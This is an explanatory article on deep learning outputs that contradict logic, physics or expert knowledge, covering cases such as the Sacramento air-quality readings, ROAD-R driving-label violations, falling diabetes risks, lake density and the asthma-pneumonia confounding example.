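# Deep learning outputs that contradict expert knowledge, known facts and common sense, and why some settings cannot tolerate them

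## What it means for a model to contradict what is known

Deep learning is a way of programming computers by example. Developers collect many cases with recorded answers, and a training program adjusts a large calculation, the neural network, until its outputs come close to those answers. Neural networks classify photographs, estimate patients' risks, help to drive cars and write text. Many score very well on tests, but a network that is right in most cases can still give an answer that an expert, or anyone at all, could reject without investigating the case. Such an answer contradicts background knowledge, which is what people already know about a subject before they train a model, whether from logic, physics, expert practice or everyday life.

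### The air-quality model of 2018

A much-cited example comes from the California wildfires of 2018, when Google displayed air-quality readings from a company named BreezoMeter. Ronayne (2018), in *Ack! Distant fires leave California's capital city in a haze*, described two weeks of smoke over Sacramento that kept summer campers indoors and left ash on cars. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reported that BreezoMeter's model rated the air "good – ideal air quality for outdoor activities" while several other models rated it dangerously bad. Rudin relies on a Sacramento Bee article of 7 August 2018 and gives no cause for the error. The model was proprietary, and Rudin expected that outsiders would never learn the cause.

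*Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) cites Rudin for this case but refers to "deep learning models", whereas Rudin wrote only of machine learning, the broader family of methods that fit models to data. Scientia's *One, Two, Three, Breathe* (2017), a profile based on interviews with BreezoMeter's staff, describes the algorithm as a mixture of physical equations, statistics and interpolation between monitoring stations. It says the algorithm "incorporates machine learning" but mentions no neural network. The case is therefore a decent example of a partly learned model contradicting what people could see out of the window, but weak evidence about neural networks in particular.

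According to the profile, the platform compared each new reading with the normal trend and range, and discarded outliers as probable faults in the monitoring station. Heavy smoke produces such outliers, so this may be the cause, though nobody has confirmed it. However, BreezoMeter listed reports of active fires among its inputs on an undated page of its website. There had also been odd readings before the fires. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Air Quality & Pollution Widget Smells Off?* (March 2018) showed Beijing's air going from terrible to excellent within about 20 hours, although a change of wind could also do that.

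Some apparent contradictions arise because people measure different things. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, officials warned of a "toxic soup" while the air quality index on residents' phones looked milder. Toussaint (2025) explained in *How scientists rushed to make L.A.'s actual air quality available* that the index leaves out some of the toxins in that smoke, including lead, chlorine and bromine, so the index and the warnings could both be right. This explanation fits Sacramento poorly, since Rudin's comparison is with other air quality models.

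### How a network learns, and how developers score it

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, until the last layer produces the output. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. Before training, the weights are random and the output is meaningless.

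Training changes a network's weights to reduce the training loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the recorded answers. Cross-entropy is a common loss for yes-or-no answers. If the network gives the recorded answer a score of *p*, between 0 and 1, the loss is −ln *p*, which is 0.11 for a score of 0.9, 0.92 for 0.4, and 4.6 for 0.01. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times over batches of examples.

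A label is one of the answers a model can attach to an input, such as "fish" for a photograph. When several labels can apply at once, the network gives each its own score between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold, and the model applies every label that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.6 for "fish" means the model labels the photograph "fish".

Developers measure success on a test set, which consists of examples kept out of training. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) explains the classical assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so that the model will operate under the conditions it learned from. When the conditions differ, performance usually gets worse. A test score therefore estimates how well the model will do on more cases of the same kind. BreezoMeter's validation of its own algorithm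 shows the limits of such a score. The company drew 100 random hours from June and July 2016 and 50 random stations for each hour, hid each station's reading, and compared the algorithm's estimate with it. Scientia called the errors satisfactory. But the average error over 5,000 random comparisons can be small even if the estimates are badly wrong in the few that involve heavy smoke.

The AUC ("area under the curve"), a common test score, is the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC for "fish" depends only on the order of the fish scores, not on the threshold or the model's outputs for other labels.

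### Requirements, violations and admissible outputs

An output can be checked against background knowledge only if someone has written that knowledge in a checkable form. A piece of knowledge in that form is called a requirement, or constraint. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) illustrates this with the labels shark, trout and fish from a standard image collection. The requirements are that every shark is a fish, every trout is a fish, and no shark is a trout.

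Three yes-or-no labels allow eight outputs. An output that breaks at least one requirement is a violation, and an output that breaks none is admissible. Suppose the photograph shows a shark:

| Labels in the output | Requirement broken | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| shark, fish | none | correct |
| fish | none | admissible, but misses the shark |
| trout, fish | none | admissible, but wrong |
| no label | none | admissible, but wrong |
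| shark | every shark is a fish | violation |
| trout | every trout is a fish | violation |
| shark, trout, fish | no shark is a trout | violation |
| shark, trout | all three | violation |

"Trout, fish" is an ordinary error, because the photograph could have shown a trout and one has to look at it to know that it does not. "Shark" without "fish" is a contradiction, because no photograph could make it true. Detecting an ordinary error requires the right answer, which the user usually lacks for a new case, but a short program can detect a contradiction without it.

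Real tasks have the same structure on a larger scale. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) presents 243 requirements for a collection of driving videos with 41 labels for road users, their actions and their locations. Each requirement lists some labels as present or absent, and an output must match the list on at least one of them. The equivalent in the example above would be "not shark, or fish". Forty-one labels allow about 2.2 trillion outputs, of which 4,985,868, or roughly one in 440,000, satisfy the requirements.

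These requirements concern the output alone. Others connect the output with the input, and the Sacramento case needs one of those. "Good" is a possible reading for a city, and it becomes a contradiction only under a rule such as "if nearby monitors report dangerous levels of smoke, the reading is not good". Someone could have written that rule years before the fires. By contrast, a forecast of cleaner air than arrives is an error but does not in itself contradict what is known at the time. *Are Hourly PM2.5 Forecasts Sufficiently Accurate to Plan Your Day?* (2024) compared six forecasts, and all of them made this error seriously, substantially underestimating the pollution when wind carried Canadian wildfire smoke into Chicago in late June 2023.

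Admissibility is therefore a weak standard, and an admissible error can do as much harm as a contradiction. Its value also depends on the quality of the list of requirements. *CAffNet* (2026), which presents a network that always satisfies a certain class of constraints, warns that its guarantees do not make the constraints complete, and that relying on them too much could lead to unsafe behaviour if the list omits a relevant hazard.

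### Necessity, expertise and common sense

Background knowledge varies a great deal in how certain it is, and so does the significance of breaking it.

Logical truths are the firmest kind of knowledge a model can contradict. A patient's chance of developing diabetes within five years cannot exceed the chance within ten, because everyone who develops it within five years has also developed it within ten. Labelling a traffic light both red and green is also a logical contradiction, given what the labels mean. Physical laws rest on measurement and could in principle be revised, but an image classifier or risk model that conflicts with a well-tested law is almost certainly wrong.

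Expert knowledge is strong but revisable. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends combinations of medicines and must never pair drugs with known contraindications. Such rules come from trials, case reports and an understanding of how the drugs act, and new evidence can change them. A model that treats asthma as protection against dying of pneumonia contradicts this kind of knowledge. A doctor has very good reason to distrust it, but its claim is not impossible, unlike the claim that a shark is not a fish.

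Common sense is what nearly everyone knows without training, such as that the air is bad for running when ash is falling. It is reliable in ordinary circumstances, but hardly anyone writes it down, and its exceptions are hard to list in advance. For example, one of the driving requirements is that a traffic light cannot move, but it does move when a lorry is carrying it.

These categories are not sharply separated, and people also confuse what cannot happen with what should not happen. "Pedestrians should cross at crossings" is a sensible rule for pedestrians but a bad requirement for a model that has to recognise them, because people often cross elsewhere. Giunchiglia and colleagues left it out of ROAD-R for that reason, and kept only requirements that held for every annotation in the dataset. This cautious choice also excluded a valid rule, that nothing can move towards the camera car and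 away from it at once, because some human annotations broke it by mistake.

### Why training does not single out contradictions

A standard training loss compares scores with recorded answers, one label at a time, and adds up the results. It has no term for whether the labels make sense together. The shark photograph shows the consequence. The recorded answer is yes for shark, no for trout and yes for fish. Suppose one network gives scores of 0.9 for shark, 0.1 for trout and 0.4 for fish. At a threshold of 0.5 its output is a shark that is not a fish. Another network gives 0.4 for shark, 0.1 for trout and 0.9 for fish, so its output is simply "fish", which is true if incomplete. The cross-entropy is the same for both:

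−ln 0.9 − ln 0.9 − ln 0.4 ≈ 1.13

Training has no reason to prefer the true statement to the impossible one.

Test scores can also miss these violations. Suppose a test set contains three photographs, of a shark, a trout and a dog. The network gives the shark photograph the scores above. It gives the trout photograph 0.1 for shark, 0.9 for trout and 0.4 for fish, and the dog photograph 0.1 for everything. For each label, every positive case scores higher than every negative one, so the AUC is a perfect 1. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, two of the three outputs are violations. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would fix this example, but a developer looking only at the AUC would see no reason to do so.

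When the recorded answers obey the requirements, lowering the loss often reduces violations, since a network that reproduced every answer would obey the requirements too. But real networks don't reproduce every answer, and new inputs differ from the training examples. *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) argues that networks without built-in constraints learn statistical regularities, not logical necessities, and so satisfy constraints "often, not always". Konathala and colleagues also write that standard architectures give no guarantee for individual predictions. Where the recorded answers themselves break a rule, as some of the driving annotations did, lowering the loss pushes the network towards breaking it too.

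The word "standard" matters in these claims because developers can build some knowledge into the form of a model's output. A classifier that must choose exactly one of shark, trout and dog can never answer "shark and trout", however badly it has learned. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes a range, from networks trained without requirements, which need external validation, to networks with requirements built into their architecture. Giunchiglia and colleagues argue in *Machine Learning with Requirements* that developers should write requirements down before collecting data. On their account, it is no surprise when a model breaks a rule that nobody included in the data, training or tests.

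### When the surprising output is right

Experts are not always right when a model contradicts them. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which conventional teaching considered too high at that stage. The move startled professional commentators, and some at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose the move about one time in 10,000. It won the game, and the match by four games to one.

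The first thing to check is whether an output could be true at all. If it conflicts with a definition or with arithmetic, no later evidence can make it correct, and either the model is wrong or someone has worded the requirement badly. AlphaGo's move 37 broke with professional habit but not with any rule of Go. A developer who had made "no early stones on the fifth line" a requirement would have forbidden the move and learned nothing from it.

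If the output conflicts only with expertise or common sense, settling the disagreement requires an outcome that depends on neither the model nor the experts' opinion. In Go, that outcome is the result of play. One win is weak evidence for one move among about two hundred, so a better test would play the position out many times with the surprising move and many times with the conventional one. For air quality, the outcome is a reading from a particle monitor at the location. For a medical claim, it is what happens to new patients under comparable treatment. The evidence has to be new because checking a surprising output against the model's training data may only reproduce the pattern behind that output.

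## Outputs that logic or physics rules out

### Why separate scores can contradict each other

Suppose a driving network scores an image of a blurred traffic light 0.55 for red and 0.60 for green. At a threshold of 0.5, it labels the light both red and green, although a light cannot be both at once. Each score is plausible by itself, and an ordinary network has no step that compares the two and detects the contradiction.

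Scoring each label separately is useful on the road because a car can brake, indicate left and approach a junction at the same moment, and a network that had to pick one label would miss most of the scene. But the final step of the calculation then links "red" to "green" no more closely than to "pavement".

As with the shark and the fish, the training loss keeps the labels apart too. Written out for one label with recorded answer *y* (1 for yes, 0 for no) and score *s*, the cross-entropy is:

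−[*y* ln *s* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *s*)]

If the light was green, the red score of 0.55 adds −ln 0.45 ≈ 0.80 to the loss, and the green score of 0.60 adds −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51. Training will push the red score down, but the strength of that push at the output depends only on how far 0.55 is from the recorded 0, so it would be the same if the green score were 0.01. The labels share the network's earlier layers, so a network can learn that red and green rarely occur together. But it learns this only as a by-product of getting each label right, and its scores may not follow that pattern when the light is blurred.

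Perfectly accurate probabilities would avoid this contradiction. If lights that look like this one are red 55% of the time, they are green at most 45% of the time, so at least one of the two scores must be too high. But the developer chooses the threshold, and at 0.4 even accurate probabilities can produce a contradiction, because a light that is equally likely to be red or green scores 0.5 for both. At a high threshold, uncertainty can instead produce a traffic light with no colour, because none of the colours passes if red, amber and green each score about a third.

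Raising the threshold doesn't always prevent contradictory labels. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2023) gives an invented example in which one object scores 0.9 for both "moving" and "stopped", so every threshold up to 0.9 lets both labels through.

### Driving videos and 243 requirements

In 2022 Giunchiglia and colleagues used ROAD-R, a collection of 22 videos of about eight minutes each, to measure how often video models break such rules. Annotators had drawn a box around each road user and traffic light and given it some of 41 labels. Ten labels name the kind of agent (such as a pedestrian, a bus or a traffic light), 19 name actions, including the three signal colours, and 12 name locations.

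Of the 243 requirements, 214 forbid two labels from appearing together, such as red with green or car with bus. Another 27 allow a label only alongside certain others. For example, anything that is crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The remaining two require every box to have at least one agent and every agent except a traffic light to have a location.

The team trained six models with the same detector design but different ways of combining information from successive frames. At a threshold of 0.1, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one requirement, and the share rose to 99% at a threshold of 0.9. Giunchiglia and colleagues reprint the same chart in *Machine Learning with Requirements* and give the figure as "at least 89%" for every threshold. Both figures come from the same experiment, so the second adds no independent support.

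The most accurate of the six models broke the requirements more often than the least accurate. They scored 30.8 and 27.6 respectively on the standard accuracy measure for this task, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both how well the boxes are placed and whether the labels are correct. Six similar models are too few to establish that accuracy and compliance are unrelated in general, but these results show that a developer who picks the most accurate model may not get the most compliant one.

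All six models labelled at least one traffic light both red and green at a threshold of 0.5. One model labelled a light only red in one frame and both red and green in the next. Almost nothing in a scene can change between two frames, so a tiny difference in the image must have pushed the green score over the threshold. These were strong research models in 2022, and none was controlling a car. The team also built versions that satisfy every requirement.

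### How many of the violations are contradictions?

The violation rate above 90% probably comes largely from outputs with no labels, rather than from models constantly reporting impossible traffic lights. An output with no labels breaks exactly two requirements, the ones that call for an agent and a location. Detectors of this type produce many such outputs because they score a huge number of candidate boxes in every frame, and most of these cover road, sky or buildings. Stoian and colleagues had about 67,000 candidates per frame with the same detector on the same videos. "No labels" is the right answer for a box of empty sky, but a count that included the box would record two violations.

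The 2022 results fit this explanation well. Most predictions broke roughly two requirements, as a box with no labels does. The violation rate also rose from 90% to 99% as the threshold increased. Raising the threshold can only remove labels, so it cannot create a forbidden pair such as red with green, and missing labels must have caused the increase.

Packo (2024), in *Combining Deep Learning and Logical Constraints on ROAD-R*, partly tested this by retraining the most accurate of the six designs and counting violations only among boxes with at least one label. The violation rate now formed a U instead of rising steadily, and was lowest at thresholds of about 0.3 to 0.4. Packo attributes the higher rate at low thresholds to forbidden pairs, since many labels get through, and the higher rate at high thresholds to missing agents and locations. The blurred traffic light shows the same pattern.

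Packo gives no exact minimum. The lowest values are well below 90%, but the chart's scale starts at 40%, so a large share of the labelled boxes still broke a rule. Both results could be true. As a hypothetical example, if four in five boxes were empty and half of the others broke a rule, the overall violation rate would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. Empty boxes probably explain the difference, but this has not been established, because Packo did not have the original code for the count and had to train on 15 videos and test on three, as the annotations for the original test videos were not public.

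Even among labelled boxes, many violations are not contradictions. "Car, moving towards us" with no location breaks a requirement because it is incomplete, but it could be true. A few requirements also reflect the annotators' habits rather than facts about the world, such as the requirement that a cyclist cannot brake. Cyclists do brake, but the definition of the braking label mentions lit brake lights, and annotators never applied it to a cyclist in the videos. A model that correctly recognised a braking cyclist would therefore violate the requirement.

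Neither count separates contradictions from missing labels, so the number of true contradictions is unknown. The evidence supports the claims that all six models sometimes produced impossible outputs and that a large share of labelled boxes broke some rule, but not the headline figure's suggestion that nine in ten outputs were absurd.

### Disease risks that fall as time passes

Models that are each sensible alone can also contradict one another. Giunchiglia and colleagues demonstrated this with data from UK Biobank, which enrolled about 500,000 people in Great Britain between 2006 and 2010. They selected participants aged 40 or over with no history of diabetes, and took the 18 facts about each person that the QDiabetes risk calculator uses. They trained separate models on these facts to predict the risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years, and so on up to ten.

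The requirement is that the risk must not fall as the period gets longer. Suppose the five-year model gives a patient a risk of 8.0% and the six-year model gives 7.5%. The six-year risk is the five-year risk plus the chance of developing the disease during the sixth year:

7.5% = 8.0% + (chance in year six)

The chance in year six would have to be −0.5%, which is impossible. Either number could be right, but they cannot both be.

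Around 20% of patients received a risk that fell at least once over the ten periods when the team used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the patient's details into a probability, or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The share was over 99% with neural networks and with XGBoost, which adds up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.

A violation rate of 99% is possible even when most year-to-year steps go the right way. Ten risks make nine steps, and a fall at any step counts as a violation. If each step independently had a 60% chance of going the right way, the chance that all nine did so would be 0.6⁹, or about 1%. Real steps are not independent, so this calculation is only illustrative. The violation rate also counts a fall of a hundredth of a percentage point the same as a fall of five points.

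A patient's true risk may rise by only half a point from one year to the next. If each year's model is off by a point or so for that patient, in different directions, the predicted risk for the later year will often be lower than for the earlier one. Logistic regression probably does better because it has few parameters, so ten models fitted to the same people are similar. XGBoost is not a neural network but did as badly as the neural networks, which suggests that the problem comes from training ten separate models rather than from deep learning itself.

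Ordinary testing would miss the fault because it scores each model separately by AUC. As with the driving videos, a higher score did not mean fewer violations. Random forests had the lowest AUC at five years and the fewest violations. Giunchiglia and colleagues concede that this example probably does limited direct harm, but a doctor who saw the falling numbers would have good reason to distrust all ten.

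### Dense water above light water

Physical laws link outputs too, though usually through an equation. In a lake, denser water sinks beneath lighter water, so density should not decrease with depth. Brief exceptions occur, for example while a cooling surface layer is still sinking, but they do not last. Fresh water's density depends on its temperature, and Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues (2017), in *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)*, use this formula, with temperature *Y* in °C and density *ρ* in kilograms per cubic metre:

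*ρ* = 1000 × [1 − (*Y* + 288.9414)(*Y* − 3.9863)² / (508929.2 × (*Y* + 68.12963))]

Water is densest at about 4 °C. Suppose a network predicts 10 °C at a depth of six metres and 11 °C at seven. The formula gives densities of 999.73 and 999.63, so the prediction is a violation because it puts heavier water on top. In winter, water at 1 °C can lie above water at 4 °C, because the densities are 999.93 and 1000.00. Requiring deeper water to be colder would therefore rule out valid winter predictions, although deeper water is colder for most of the summer.

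In *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty*, Daw, Thomas and colleagues (2019) tested a standard network on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin and Falling Creek Reservoir in Virginia. The network was an LSTM, which processes a sequence step by step, in this case down through the water. Its inputs included the weather, the depth and the temperature from a conventional physics simulation. To estimate the network's uncertainty, the team ran each input 100 times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and collected the slightly different predictions.

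In these individual predictions, 32% of the comparisons between neighbouring depths in Lake Mendota had denser water on top, as did 28% in Falling Creek. Averaging the 100 predictions lowered the rates to 10% and 7%, because random errors partly cancel. Averaging helps anyone who needs only a single best estimate, but a biologist who wants to know the range of conditions fish might face needs the individual predictions, many of which describe a lake that could not persist.

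Daw and colleagues used a strict threshold, allowing a density difference of only 0.00001 kilograms per cubic metre, which at 10 °C corresponds to about a ten-thousandth of a degree. When a lake is well mixed, neighbouring depths have almost the same temperature, so a tiny error in the predictions can reverse their order. Some of the 32% must therefore be reversals too small for a thermometer in the lake to detect. Others are visible in the predicted profiles from October 2013, which stay close to the measurements but zigzag with depth.

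Earlier studies had found networks that were more accurate than a physics simulation and yet broke the density rule far more often. *Physics Guided Recurrent Neural Networks For Modeling Dynamical Systems* (2018) reports this for Lake Mendota, and Karpatne and colleagues for Mille Lacs in Minnesota:

| Source and lake | Model | Typical error (°C) | Violations of the density rule |
|---|---|---|---|
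| Karpatne and colleagues, Mille Lacs | physics simulation | 1.69 | almost none |
| | neural network | 1.18 | almost 73% of time-steps |
| *Physics Guided Recurrent Neural Networks For Modeling Dynamical Systems*, Mendota | physics simulation | 2.65 | 0.5% of depths and dates |
| | recurrent neural network | 1.60 | 20% of depths and dates |
| Daw and colleagues, Mendota | LSTM, individual predictions | 2.25 | 32% of neighbouring depths |
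| | LSTM, average of 100 | 1.63 | 10% of neighbouring depths |

The three sources' percentages are not comparable. For Mille Lacs, Karpatne and colleagues had about 23 depths on an average day, and they report the share of time-steps with a violation, not the share of depths. A single reversal can make a whole day count as a violation, so violations in 73% of time-steps could involve a much smaller share of depths.

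The comparison within each lake is more informative. The simulation obeys the density rule because its programmers built the physics in, but its temperatures were further from the measurements than the network's. As in the driving videos, accuracy and compliance with the rules have to be checked separately. Which matters more depends on the use. The network is the better choice for someone who wants the water temperature at a beach. Someone studying whether oxygen from the surface reaches the bottom needs the densities in the right order, because that order governs whether the layers mix.

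Checking the rule also reveals errors where nobody has taken measurements. Mille Lacs had temperature readings at only three depths on 2 October 2012. One version of Karpatne and colleagues' network, which took the simulation's output as an extra input, made predictions that were reasonably close at all three. But below six metres, where there were no readings, its predicted density began to fall with depth. A test score could not have detected this error, because it compares predictions with measurements. The whole Mille Lacs dataset had 7,072 measurements, while the team could check the density rule at almost 300,000 combinations of depth and date.

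### Weather that does not add up

AI weather models are a harder case because they now match or beat the best conventional forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. Conventional models solve the equations of air flow step by step. Most AI models instead learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional model, and their outputs need not satisfy those equations.

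Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, checked ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020. One check was whether the total water vapour in the atmosphere followed the trend in ERA5. Another concerned geostrophic balance, in which large-scale winds away from the equator blow roughly along lines of equal pressure, at a speed that depends on how tightly the lines are packed.

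Their third check was hydrostatic balance, which links temperature to height. Warm air takes up more room, so the temperature and humidity of the air between two pressure levels determine how thick that layer is. Between 850 and 500 hectopascals, for example, air averaging 270 kelvin (−3 °C) forms a layer about 4,190 metres thick, and each extra degree adds about 15.5 metres. A forecast in which this layer warms by a degree without thickening violates hydrostatic balance.

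The table gives the results at ten days. Zero means the same as ERA5, and a negative imbalance means the model was closer to perfect balance than ERA5 was.

| Model | Drift in water vapour (% per day) | Extra wind imbalance (m/s) | Extra hydrostatic imbalance (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (conventional) | −0.10 | 0.17 | −1.7 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.27 | 1.76 | −12.3 |
| GraphCast | +0.18 | 2.08 | −19.5 |
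| FuXi | no humidity data | 28.79 | −33.6 |
| NeuralGCM (part physics, part network) | +0.02 | −0.50 | −11.9 |

Over ten days, Pangu-Weather's atmosphere lost about 2.7% of its water vapour relative to ERA5, while GraphCast's gained about 1.8%. The conventional model also drifted, by about 1%, so perfect conservation is too strict a standard. The clear failure was in FuXi's winds, which by day ten departed from the pressure pattern by almost 29 metres per second (over 100 kilometres an hour) more than ERA5's did. Kasteleyn and colleagues also found too much fine detail in FuXi's winds, which may be artificial noise. Similar noise in its pressure fields, if present, would inflate the measured departure, because the calculation depends on differences between neighbouring points.

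By contrast, every model was closer to hydrostatic balance than ERA5. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute this to smoothing. When a storm's future position is uncertain, a network can lower its average error by predicting a blurred mixture of the possibilities. The hydrostatic relation is almost linear, so a mixture of balanced atmospheres is itself nearly balanced. Such a forecast passes the physical check even though it flattens the storm. ERA5 also has small imbalances, mostly because its producers interpolate between levels and blend in observations, so being closer to balance than ERA5 means little.

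Smoothing also complicates the wind check. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) compares GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather with a version of ERA5 smoothed to the same level of detail, and finds a very similar degree of geostrophic balance in the models and the smoothed data. Several AI models have therefore learned this physical relation for large-scale winds from data alone, so FuXi's result does not apply to AI weather models in general.

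The results are different when a model runs for months. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*, ran the AI model FourCastNet 3 five times from each of four dates in 2021, feeding every prediction back in as the next input. The model outputs temperature, humidity and the heights of pressure levels as separate quantities, much as the driving models output separate scores for red and green. Each prediction therefore implies two thicknesses for every layer of air, one from the heights and one from the temperature and humidity.

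In ERA5 the typical mismatch between the two is 8 to 15 metres, largely because the calculation is approximate. Wang and colleagues set an alarm at 16 metres. All 20 runs crossed it and later blew up, meaning that their numbers grew without limit. They crossed it at least 58 days before the end, with a median of 66 days. At that point the median run's global surface temperature differed from ERA5's by 0.06 °C. About a month later the difference typically exceeded 10 °C. The mismatch was largest in the tropical stratosphere, far above the layer that Kasteleyn and colleagues checked, so the good ten-day results are consistent with the later collapse.

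The evidence that the imbalance caused the collapse is weaker. When the team nudged the heights back towards balance after the alarm, all 20 runs lasted the full two years, which suggests that the imbalance contributed. But the correction also restrained extreme stratospheric winds and surface temperatures, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the cause. The 20 runs also cannot be used to estimate a false alarm rate, because every uncorrected run eventually failed, even though ten of them dropped back below 16 metres for a while after first crossing it.

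## Patterns in the data that mislead the model

A model can also contradict expert knowledge because it has correctly learned a misleading pattern in its data. Hospital records describe patients whom doctors have already treated, and X-ray archives contain traces of the machines and departments that produced them. A pattern can be real in such data and still lead to a wrong prediction for the next patient. These outputs break no rule of logic or physics, so the checks described so far would not catch them.

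### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which costs less and is safer for people who do not need a hospital bed. Neural networks were the most accurate models. They reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and led by about 0.02 on another.

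The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, whereas doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia.

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalled that the team asked the project's doctors about the rule. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals admit them at once, possibly straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.

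The 2015 paper states as fact that these patients usually went directly to intensive care, while Caruana's later account says "probably". Intensive care is the doctors' explanation of the pattern, and a very plausible one, but neither account gives the share of patients who went directly there.

### How treatment reverses the pattern

An invented example shows how good care can make a dangerous condition look protective. Suppose a hospital sends 90% of its pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, but only 10% of the others:

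| | Deaths with asthma | Deaths without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 54 of 900 (6%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Ordinary care | 30 of 100 (30%) | 1,080 of 9,000 (12%) |
| All patients | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 1,120 of 10,000 (11.2%) |

Asthma makes death more likely under either kind of care. Yet the bottom row, which is all that a model sees if its data leave out the treatment, has fewer deaths among patients with asthma. The overall rates are weighted averages:

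with asthma: 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 30% = 8.4%

without asthma: 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.2%

The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 come from the doctors' decisions, not from the disease. This is confounding, in which a hidden cause or intervention makes a pattern in the data misleading. The example assumes that patients in both kinds of care were equally ill on arrival. Real intensive care units take the sickest patients, so their death rates are usually higher than those of ordinary wards, and the effect of treatment is harder to see.

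If the hospital relied on the bottom row and gave all 1,000 patients with asthma ordinary care, about 300 of them would die instead of 84. Using the model would cause these extra deaths because it would change the treatment that had made the prediction true.

More records of the same kind would not help, since a million patients would give the same 8.4%. Recording the treatment would help somewhat, but very few patients with asthma went without intensive care, and those few would probably be the mildest cases. Some datasets have no untreated patients to compare. In *Opening the "Black Box"*, a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave the example of a hospital where every patient with certain heart conditions gets a daily baby aspirin. No model can learn from that hospital's records what would happen to these patients without the aspirin.

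The same prediction can be right for another purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer predicting how many patients will survive under existing care should count asthma as lowering the risk, because with that care it does. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the risk without that care. Requiring that asthma never lower the predicted risk would therefore suit the hospital but make the insurer's model worse.

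### What the team knew about the network

The rule-learning program produced the rule that asthma lowered risk, and the claim that the neural networks had learned the same thing is an inference. Caruana and colleagues wrote that the networks had "certainly" learned it, while Caruana was "pretty sure" in his 2017 account. The inference is reasonable because logistic regression also learned that asthma lowered risk, and a more accurate model would be unlikely to miss a pattern that two simpler ones had found. Neither account includes a direct test, which would have been easy to do by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and checking whether the network's predicted risk fell.

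Caruana and colleagues list three ways they could have fixed the asthma problem: retraining the network without asthma patients, dropping the asthma column, or recording every asthma patient as a death. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned, and chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand from negative to zero or positive. Nobody used the network to advise on real patients, so the case is evidence of a danger noticed in time, not of an injury.

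### A model that experts can edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a generalised additive model. It held 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. An additive model gives each fact its own term and adds the terms up:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + *f*(age) + *f*(asthma) + *f*(temperature) + ...

Here *p* is the chance of death, and the left side is the log-odds. Each *f* is a separate curve fitted to the data, so a doctor can see on a graph how risk changes with age or temperature. This version also had ten terms for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer, for 56 terms in all.

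On 4,352 patients kept out of training, the model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. According to Caruana, it was as accurate on these data as the best neural networks of the 1990s. Making the model readable reduced its accuracy little, if at all, here, but an additive model can handle a table of 46 medical facts much more easily than the pixels of an X-ray.

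The model again learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time anyone could see the effect on a graph and change it. Suppose a patient's other terms and the baseline add up to −2.0, and the asthma term contributes −0.3, for a total of −2.3, or a 9.1% chance of death. Deleting the asthma term raises the total to −2.0, or 11.9%. Redrawing it as +0.3 raises the total to −1.7, or 15.4%. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so an expert can delete one without shifting the model's average score.

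The expert cannot determine from the data whether +0.3 is the right value, and has to rely on medical knowledge or other studies. Editing the term after training is also better than removing asthma from the data beforehand. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are among the other 45 facts, and if asthma were missing, their terms could pick up part of the same misleading pattern. This may be why Caruana wrote in 2017 that removing such variables does not solve the problem, although the 2015 paper had named removal as a possible repair for the network.

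The graphs also revealed patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected early and aggressive treatment again, but had not confirmed it, and they proposed to investigate before editing either term. (Caruana's 2017 account mentions heart disease and chest pain.)

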